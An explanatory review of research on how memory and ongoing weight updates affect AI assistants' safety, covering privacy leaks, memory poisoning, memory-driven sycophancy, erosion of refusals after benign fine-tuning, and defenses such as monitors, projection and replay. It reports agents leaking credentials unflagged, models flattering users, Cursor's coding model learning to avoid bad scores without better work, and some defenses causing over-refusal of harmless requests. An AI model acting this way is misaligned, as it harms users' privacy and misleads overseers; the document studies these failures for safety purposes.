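The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. The violation rate usually rose as the memory grew. On the invented offices, designs that search the whole history for similar entries reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent entries, stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On Enron the rates were lower, at about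 0.05 to 0.15, but followed the same pattern.

Shuffling the interactions before replaying them didn't remove the trend. One design, which arranges its memory as a tree, did much better when the order was completely random, but for most designs the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

### Why the rates overstate the danger

Al-Tawaha and colleagues picked the test requests from ordinary emails on which at least one memory design had already produced a violation in a pilot run. This makes the effect of memory easier to measure with only 40 requests, but the rates can't be used to estimate everyday risk. A rate of 0.4, for example, doesn't mean that an office assistant would leak something in 40% of its replies.

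The selection of requests may also exaggerate how quickly the rates grow. If the pilot used assistants with large memories, it selected requests that go wrong when the memory is large, and those would look safer with a small one. The researchers also tested randomly chosen requests and found the same upward trend at lower rates, which supports the direction of the result but not its size.

Another problem is that the language model used to identify unsafe responses flagged too many. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs of responses and agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases that the model had labeled memory-induced, though they found none that it had missed. For the registrar, they agreed with 29% of the model's labels. In one case, the model had flagged a response for giving a student his own graduation status. If about half the labels were wrong throughout the experiment, rates of 0.3 to 0.5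 would actually be 0.15 to 0.25.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes raise all the rates equally and so can't create an upward trend, but that is doubtful for some of them. In one false alarm, the retrieved text included another patient's lab results, and the model wrongly reported that the reply mentioned that patient. A longer memory probably supplies more such records, and so more chances for the same mistake.

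### Agents that handle passwords

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a language model to judge the responses. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works on the user's computer with access to files and the command line. The agents keep their memory in plain text files, which they read and edit themselves.

In a typical task, a developer asks the agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running properly. The agent writes it and saves a note about the procedure. In a later session, the developer asks it to run the check, and the agent exposes login credentials by following its note. The researchers used unique strings of text as the credentials so that they could detect leaks automatically. They counted a violation if one of these strings appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool use.

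Before each of these 20 tasks, the researchers filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless conversations with developers. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, violations became more common as this material grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

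With 20 tasks, a rate of 0.10 is two failures and 0.30 is six, so the individual figures are imprecise. The seven increases also aren't independent, because they share the same tasks and added conversations. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as a judging error. A busy agent could quickly accumulate 20,000 tokens, which is only 2% of a million-token context window.

The paper offers two explanations for the rise in violations. A longer memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or frequent talk of configurations and services may make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these because all the added conversations were about software development. Adding the same amount of text about cooking instead would help separate them. If violations rose just as much, the length of the memory would be the main problem, and deleting old conversations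 on any subject should reduce violations.

### Misleading records and bad feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with a memory that is already misleading. Some entries are correct, while others leave out a warning or turn one good experience into a general rule. For example, an assistant might have a stored note that coffee relieved someone's headache and recommend coffee without mentioning any medical caution. The benchmark has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and food safety. It also has 83 tasks that involve tools such as email. For these tasks, the memory contains records of earlier jobs that seemed to succeed but included a mistake, such as sharing a document without checking who should see it.

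Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the assistant's response to one round goes into its memory before the next. In some runs, a simulated user also gives feedback, praising risky shortcuts and complaining about careful answers. This exaggerates what could easily happen in an office. An assistant that learns from feedback may stop checking discrepancies if an employee thanks it for closing the month's accounts quickly and grumbles when it pauses to check one.

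Averaged over nine models, the share of unsafe answers was 76% in the first round and 75% in the third. With the bad feedback, it was 86% by the third round. In the models also tested without the misleading memory, that memory had a larger effect than the feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of the first-round questions with no memory and 67% with the misleading one.

On tool tasks, the share of unsafe responses rose over the three rounds from 76% to 84% without feedback and from 75% to 90% with it, probably because the later tasks were harder, as with the Enron mailbox. Two models also did these tasks without any memory, and they deteriorated just as much. Qwen3-32B went from 78% to 89% without memory and from 77% to 89% with it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that misleading notes lead to worse advice, but it provides little evidence on whether they make an agent's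 use of tools less safe.

These figures come from tests in which the researchers wrote memories to mislead the models, and companies have since replaced those models. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 49% of first-round questions, compared with 89% for the older GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

Even accurate memories can make an agent less safe. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes tests in which true personal facts make a harmful request look legitimate, and others in which several harmless experiences become harmful when an agent combines them.

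Outsiders can also corrupt a memory deliberately, which researchers call memory poisoning. An assistant may save material from emails, documents and websites that other people control, so an attacker could add a false or harmful entry to its memory without access to the user's account. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that memory can become "silently authoritative", because the assistant later treats the entry as ordinary knowledge. Without memory, the attack would normally end with the session.

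### Memory and flattery

Assistants seem to get worse at telling users they're wrong as they learn more about them, whereas a colleague who knows someone well can be better at it. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to study sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their normal questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

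Without any personal information, the models gave sycophantic answers 30% to 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile, which a model wrote from the student's conversations, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile did not significantly change the rate for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, but Llama became more sycophantic when it received the conversations themselves.

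The three models that reacted strongly to profiles reacted much less to the full conversations, by 12 points or fewer. This may be partly because the researchers gave the models the profiles with a prompt to personalize their answers. If so, vendors could reduce flattery by changing how they tell a model to use its memory.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with invented users. Agreement counted as inappropriate only when the user's claim deserved a correction or at least some doubt. Across 14 models and 3,298 test messages, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

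A profile of a different person had little effect, which suggests that the facts about the user matter, not just the presence of a profile. The increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. These results are more reassuring than those from the students' conversations, especially for newer models, but an invented one-paragraph profile contains much less information than an office assistant would collect in a year.

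Memory systems can make the problem worse by storing only one side of a conversation. Suppose a partner at the accounting firm insists that customer deposits count as revenue, and the assistant explains why they don't. If the memory keeps the partner's claim and drops the explanation, the assistant may treat deposits as revenue in next month's report.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs that three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs than if it sees the original conversation. The researchers created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it could see the original conversation. It switched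 in 18.1% of cases with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with a memory system.

With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake in the earlier conversation (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). But it fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake, which is consistent with a memory that mostly stores the user's side. When the user had been right, the same systems corrected 72% to 87% of the model's own mistakes on moral questions, so the model seems to follow remembered opinions whether or not they are correct.

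*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that encourage flattery: strong beliefs, preferences tied to a person's identity, and claims of expertise. Claims of expertise are probably the hardest to handle at work, because a senior accountant's views on accounting usually deserve extra weight, and an assistant that ignored them would be less useful.

Telling an assistant to be careful with its memory has a similar drawback. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models, and every system lowered accuracy on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63% with it. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised scores by up to 32 points when a memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered them by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?"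 made the results worse on average.

In three of the systems, more than 60% of errors occurred after the software had retrieved the relevant memory. One system, A-Mem, almost always retrieved both a user's old preference and the new one, but Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only about 24% of the time. Better search alone wouldn't fix this, because the model also has to work out which preference is current.

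### Storing and retrieving less

The simplest remedy is to retrieve less, as short-term memory did in the office experiments. But an assistant that keeps only recent entries would lose the accounting firm's definition of "active customer" after a busy week. Keeping a separate memory for each client or patient is more promising, since a search on behalf of Patient B would never reach Patient A's notes. However, as with project-only memory, useful lessons from one client or patient wouldn't carry over to others.

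A gentler option is to let old entries fade. Lam and colleagues propose giving each one a weight of

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the software last successfully retrieved the entry, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ control how fast the weight falls. With $\eta$ at 90 days and $\kappa$ at 1, an entry that nobody has used for 180 days has a weight of about 0.14. The system would archive or delete entries below a chosen weight. The weakness is that every retrieval resets the clock, so an outdated address that the assistant uses each week would never fade.

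Al-Tawaha and colleagues also recommend caution with summaries, because some of their worst designs often retrieve summarized material. The evidence for this is weaker. The basic long-term memory stores everything word for word and still had one of the steeper increases, and one design they cite as an example of heavy summarizing mostly retrieves original text by their own scoring. With only eight designs that differ in many ways, it's hard to isolate the effect of summaries.

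Bensal and colleagues found that replacing Mem0's short notes with a prose summary of each conversation, covering both the user and the assistant, reduced the rate at which GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistakes on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning in the prompt that memories might be wrong lowered the rate of adopted mistakes only to 26.5% and slightly reduced recall.

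The two findings are compatible, because a summary of one conversation can preserve the assistant's correction, while a summary that merges several employees' emails can leave unclear who was promised what. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend their summaries for real products yet, because they have no way to update the summaries when facts change.

Agents can also correct their own memory. In MemEvoBench, giving agents web search and a tool for rewriting misleading memory entries cut unsafe answers to first-round questions from 76% to 38% on average. On the tool tasks, agents had the correction tool but no web search, and the share fell only from 76% to 69%. Models probably found it easier to check a claim about headaches than to notice that an old procedure had skipped a safety step.

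### Checks before the assistant answers

A memory can cause a leak only if the software retrieves it, so a separate program can check the retrieved entries before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved entry. It also considers each entry's age and similarity to the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspicious entries, answer without memory or send the case to a person.

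The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was much lower. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine the two measures, of 0.692 and 0.573. With recall $R$ and precision $P$, the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, so

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

This gives a precision of about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar. The true figures are probably lower, because the monitor was trained to predict the overly suspicious language model's labels. Human reviewers agreed with 62% of that model's memory-induced labels for the medical practice and 29% for the registrar. If the same shares apply here, only about a third of the medical practice's alarms and an eighth of the registrar's would have been real violations.

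False alarms would make up an even larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases carried the violation label, the monitor must have raised an alarm on about 36% of the others. Suppose an office sends its assistant 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 would cause a leak. At that rate, the monitor would catch nearly all 10 but also stop about 356 harmless requests. If each alarm takes an employee two minutes to check, the office would need about 12 hours of work a day. At $50 an hour, it would pay about $60 for each leak prevented.

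This is probably too pessimistic, because ordinary requests should be easier to clear than ones the researchers chose because they cause trouble. Even so, $60 is a low price for keeping a patient's records private but a high one for keeping an old ZIP code out of an email. Employees who see mostly false alarms may also start approving everything without reading it.

Answering without memory takes less staff time, but the assistant then couldn't use what it had learned for about a third of requests. If the 5.5-point benefit in the code repair test were spread evenly over all tasks, about 3.5 points would remain. The loss could be larger, because the monitor is most likely to raise an alarm when the memory contains a lot of closely related material, which is also when memory should help most. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured how well the monitor predicts violations, but did not measure how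 useful the assistant remains when the system acts on the alarms.

More precise checks would let a system neutralize one bad memory and keep the rest. The most direct way to find out whether a memory is causing harm is to rerun the task with that memory neutralized, but an agent that retrieves five memories would need five extra runs. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do these reruns in advance and use the results to train a small model that can quickly score each memory during real work. They designed it for deliberate attacks, so it may be worse at spotting an accurate note about the wrong patient.

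With current monitors, an employer would probably do best to let the assistant answer flagged internal requests without memory, and to pay for human review only when a message is going to a client or patient.

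## Experiments on safety when a model's weights are updated

A monitor that screens an assistant's stored notes can't prevent unsafe behavior that comes from the model's weights. Even harmless training data, such as code and science questions, can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. In one set of experiments, after three rounds of such training, the share of harmful requests that three small open models carried out rose by 6 to 28 percentage points on average. Several methods prevent most of this damage, but some also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

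### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and catastrophic forgetting can affect this skill like any other. If an accounting firm trains the model on the firm's reports, the updates that improve the model's accounting may also change weights on which refusals or honesty depend. The firm could easily miss this, because a test of accounting skill would show only the improvement.

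Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data could weaken a model's safety training, and others have since confirmed it many times. Refusals may be unusually easy to lose. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, cite research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response, so the model learns little more than to begin with a refusal phrase. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly suggests that refusals are easy to overwrite when they are unlike the model's usual language. It also reports that adding safety examples doesn't reliably preserve safety through later fine-tuning.

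*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that longer training on math and code kept improving accuracy while unsafe behavior gradually increased, whichever defense the researchers used. A firm that trains until accuracy stops improving will therefore probably lose more safety than one that stops earlier.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $g_{\text{task}}$ the gradient of its error on the new task, which points in the direction where that error rises fastest. An ordinary training step moves the opposite way:

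$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a second error, with gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$, measures how far the model is from giving safe answers. A small step changes this safety error by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety error rises.

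For example, a model might have only two weights, with $g_{\text{task}} = (1, -3)$, $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The ordinary step changes the weights by $(-0.1, +0.3)$, which lowers the task error by about 1.0 but raises the safety error by 0.2.

Projection removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}\, g_{\text{safe}} = (1,-3) - \frac{-2}{2}(1,1) = (2,-2)$$

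The step is now $(-0.2, +0.2)$. Both weights still change, but their effects on safety cancel out. The task error falls by 0.8, so the model gets 80% of the improvement without a loss of safety. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, projection would reduce the step to zero and the model would learn nothing.

A real model has billions of weights and more than one safety direction to protect. The calculation is also exact only for very small steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it is therefore falsely reassuring. As the weights move, the gradient changes direction, and training that was harmless at first can start to move the weights in the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, movement in those directions grows with the square of training time $t$, and the damage grows with the square of that movement.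 The damage then grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and at that rate doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

The proof covers only the early part of training and depends on the path bending toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues' experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, confirmed that safety depends especially strongly on a few directions but didn't test the fourth-power law. So their claim that fine-tuning inevitably damages safety is too strong as a general rule. The advice that follows from it, to recalculate the protected directions as training proceeds, has better support.

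Some of that support comes from research on the opposite problem, in which safety training damages general abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one or two stages of safety training and used projection to protect skills such as truthfulness and following instructions. In one test on Qwen, ordinary safety training lowered a factual accuracy score from 3.33 to 1.57. With projection, the score was 3.35 when the software recalculated the protected directions every five steps. Without any recalculation it was 1.50, so outdated directions gave no protection on this measure.

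After two stages, Qwen's score for resisting harmful requests had risen from 45 to 97 with projection and to 96 without it. Its score for following instructions stayed at 64 with projection but fell to 52 without it. Llama gained slightly less safety with projection than without it, but kept more of its ability to follow instructions. In a separate comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. A vendor could use this method to repair an assistant's refusals without erasing what it had learned at a customer's office, though nobody seems to have tested that.

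### Three rounds of ordinary training

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six possible orders. They then gave the models 240 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons.

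Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests before training and an average of 68.7% afterward across the six orders. Llama's average rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. In a check with Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. No order brought any of the three models back to its original level, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. It was highest when the science questions came last. When they came first, the rate was only 10.4% after that round. A vendor therefore can't measure the effect of each dataset separately and add up the results.

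Some of the caution Llama lost was excessive. Before training, it refused 72% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and afterward it refused only 12%. Some employers would welcome that change, but the training seems to have made the model more compliant in general without making it better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Protecting safety across several domains

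Guo and colleagues propose SafeAnchor, which applies projection to a series of updates. They adapted Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to medicine, law and programming, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score, out of 100, averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Under ordinary training, Llama's score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, then to 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming.

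SafeAnchor uses 500 examples to find the directions that matter most for safety, and removes most or all of each update's movement along them. After training on each domain, it recalculates the directions and tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it runs a short round of repair training. With this method, Llama's final safety score was 85.2, and its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 after ordinary training. Mistral's safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6, compared with 39.2 after ordinary training, and its average task score was 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training. The process took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

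After two more domains, finance and science, Llama's safety score was 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 without it. The method slows the decline to about two points per update but doesn't stop it. At that rate, a year of monthly updates would lower the score by about 24 points, although the experiment included only five updates.

The scores call for some caution. An average of 91.4 across refusals, bias and truthfulness requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even if the model was perfect on the other two. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of only 38 to 50 on the same truthfulness benchmark for newer models after fine-tuning. The benchmark has several scoring methods, which may explain the gap. The fall to 43.6 is too large to come from refusals alone, because even a drop from 100% to zero would lower the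 average by only 33 points. Either ordinary training also severely damaged truthfulness or fairness, or something is unusual about the measurements. Another group should reproduce the results before a vendor relies on the exact figures.

SafeAnchor's safety score also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which projection can make much more common. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested an older method, SafeLoRA, which projects the updates after training. It lowered Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 38% to 20%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 11% to 44%. On Mistral, the same setting slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. A stricter setting worked much better on the one task order they tried, so a vendor would have to tune the method for each model.

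### Choosing gentler training examples

Bach and colleagues change which examples the model learns from, not the training steps. For each example, they measure the size of the gradient, which is large when the model's own answer would be very different from the target. They keep the 20% of each batch with gradient sizes closest to the median. Examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety, and many of them had very short target answers, although the models normally write long ones.

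They trained three models on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. In a preliminary test, the original Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had complied with only 2% and 3% of harmful requests. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were:

- Qwen2.5-7B: 36.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% with selected examples.
- Llama-3.1-8B: 44.2% and 18.3%.
- Qwen3-4B: 16.6% and 6.0%.

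Average task scores rose by 2 to 4 points on the Qwen models and stayed the same on Llama. Computing the gradients added 51% overhead. The rates varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 17 points for Llama even with selected examples, so a vendor couldn't safely assume every version would be close to the average.

Some of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. Choosing examples at random lowered Llama's rate from 44.2% to 31.9%, almost half of the total improvement, but helped much less on Qwen2.5.

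This method might work poorly for an employer because a correction often has a large gradient. If the assistant confidently counts trial accounts as active customers and the accounting firm wants them excluded, the filter could discard the examples that teach the new rule. The math and medical questions in the experiment don't test this, since they mostly build on knowledge the model already has.

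### Replaying the original model's behavior

A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes safety examples into each new dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several continual-learning methods on one new task, and a form of replay gave the best balance of safety and task performance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over three tasks, adding the same 500 examples to each. Most were harmful requests with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests with helpful answers.

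The experiment compared two ways of using these examples. Training directly on the written answers cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1%, but it then refused 66% of the harmless requests that resembled them, up from 13% before any training. When trained instead to match its original predictions on the same examples, Mistral still complied with 47% of harmful requests, close to its original 52%, and refused 18% of the harmless ones. Task scores were similar under both methods, so a firm that measured only those scores wouldn't notice the difference.

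Matching the original model's predictions is a good choice if that model was already safe. With Llama, this kept compliance with harmful requests at 5% and refusals of a second set of harmless requests at about 5%. Training directly on the written answers raised those refusals to 25%. Both sets of harmless requests include some that sound dangerous, so an accounting firm would see fewer refusals in ordinary work.

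### Training on answers that software can check

The damage may also depend on how the model learns the new task. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward for a correct math answer or working code. The paper reports that this training improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and maintained or improved their safety on five sets of harmful requests.

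According to the theory, safety stays the same if safe and unsafe responses are equally successful. That condition plausibly holds for math, because refusing to help with a crime has nothing to do with getting an equation right.

Office work often breaks that condition. Suppose an assistant checks an account carefully 80% of the time and takes an unsafe shortcut the other 20%. If users approve of the careful method 60% of the time and the faster shortcut 90% of the time, the theory's formula for the trained model gives

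$$\frac{0.8\,e^{0.6/\beta}}{0.8\,e^{0.6/\beta} + 0.2\,e^{0.9/\beta}}$$

as the new share of careful checks, where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share falls from 80% to 17%. Cho and colleagues' results are therefore encouraging for assistants that learn from software tests, but less so for those that learn from users' approval.

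### How closely the tests resemble an office

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Larger models might do better or worse. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models revert more strongly to their behavior from before safety training. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, though all the models they tested were small.

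The experiments also run few updates. Three to five rounds might represent a year of quarterly updates, but an assistant that learned every night would go through hundreds. Each nightly update would probably be much smaller, and nobody has established whether many small updates do more or less damage than a few large ones with the same data.

An employer's data would also be messier than a set of exam questions, because it would mix corrections, client letters and work that employees had approved without reading closely. Springer and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice made models about as harmful as training on openly harmful data did. A firm whose staff often approve careless tax advice could unintentionally create a similar problem.

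Most of these researchers treat safety mainly as refusing direct requests for help with something harmful. Accountants rarely make such requests, and their employers are more likely to worry about leaked client records, unauthorized promises and confident mistakes. Guo and colleagues and Bach and colleagues do measure truthfulness, but none of the researchers repeat the office tests of leaks and unauthorized promises after a weight update. If a model refuses less after an update, other behavior from the same stage of training may have weakened too, but this is still a guess.

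### Frozen models in a changing world

Keeping the weights fixed would avoid this erosion. But in *Position*, a paper in favor of reinforcement learning after release, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that fixed systems also become unsafe. The world changes, partly because of the systems' own actions, and their owners' goals and legal duties change too. Situations arise that the training never covered. A frozen assistant might give advice based on a repealed tax rule or fall for a new kind of fraudulent email. Updates can also repair faults, such as a tendency to reveal passwords.

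Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum that slowly rusts. A program has to swing a rod upright while friction at the joint increases. A version that keeps learning adapts to the friction, while copies saved and frozen every 30,000 steps start to fail. Without rust, the frozen copies eventually do just as well. The experiment clearly shows that a fixed system's performance can decline, but it doesn't test whether a language model stays safe as it learns.

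The argument is strong against never updating a model, but much weaker against retraining it occasionally and testing each version fully before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but object that people usually decide when and how it happens, which limits the system to what those people know. For safety, this human control is mostly an advantage, because someone can reject a bad version before any customer uses it.

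Retraining periodically and testing each version before release delays new information. If a vendor retrains every $T$ days and tests each version for $d$ days, the newest information in the model is on average about $T/2 + d$ days old. With quarterly retraining and two weeks of testing, that is around 59 days. This would be far too slow for matching drivers with passengers, one of Behdin and colleagues' commercial examples. But governments usually announce tax changes in advance, and a firm can put an urgent new rule in a note. A vendor can also block a newly discovered attack with a filter outside the model while it prepares the next version.

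A vendor can also avoid a long chain of updates by occasionally retraining from the original checkpoint on all the data collected so far. If a customer produces 5,000 examples a month, monthly updates train on 60,000 examples over a year. Retraining every quarter uses 15,000, then 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000, or 150,000 in total. That is 2.5 times as much training, which is affordable for a small adapter. The longer final run could still weaken safety, but the vendor would have only four versions to test in a year and could compare each one with the same original.

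For most office work, this probably provides most of the benefit of weight updates with less risk. Continuous updates make more sense where conditions change within hours, feedback is quick and reliable, and a single mistake does little harm.

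## Assistants already trained on their users' behavior

Programming comes closer than most office work to meeting those conditions, because a developer can often judge a suggested edit within minutes and undo a bad one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated its models' weights from users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a live trial, its coding model became slightly better and noticeably faster. But it also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' ratings in a much slower process, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw a model that flattered people.

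Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies' own reports. These are good evidence that such failures can happen and of how staff found them, since companies have little reason to invent embarrassing faults. But they can't show how common the failures are, because companies choose which ones to publish and may not notice them all.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with simplified numbers. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

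$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If they had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

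Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does more complicated work, such as reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argued that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They therefore added training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

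1. Cursor releases a checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with it.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

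The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because this training works best on sessions produced by the version of the model being trained. Sessions from earlier versions make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions of a product given to different users. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the trial, the margins of error or the starting rates. If these are relative changes and 10% of requests previously led to a dissatisfied message, there would be about one fewer such message per 320 requests. Few programmers would notice that, though many would probably notice the shorter delay.

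Cursor seems to have gained much more from other kinds of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a CursorBench score of 61.3% for Composer 2, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, after extensive training on code and simulated tasks. Benchmark scores aren't directly comparable with the live results, but Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, also described live training as a way to refine an already good model. He explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback.

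Live training is also less efficient than training in simulation, according to the same podcast. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and the training software can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model normally gets only one attempt, and a bad one wastes the user's time as well as computing time.

### Learning from one organization

In March, Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations. A tailored version would be much closer to the assistant that employers want, but Cursor doesn't report such a product in its later accounts. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, attributes the new model's improvement to harder simulated tasks and new training methods, and doesn't mention live training or versions for individual organizations.

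Cursor still used feedback from users, though not necessarily by training on it directly. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) describes a slower loop in which Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find a model's weaknesses, then designs tests and training tasks to correct them. This gives people more chances to decide what the model should learn.

A single organization may not produce enough data to train its own version. Live rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues found that training needs large batches to make progress. A customer with a thousandth of Composer's traffic could need up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to produce as much data as Cursor gets in one five-hour cycle. A company might need less data if its work is very uniform or if Cursor trains only a small adapter. Even so, Patel's worry about too little data seems justified for all but the largest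 customers.

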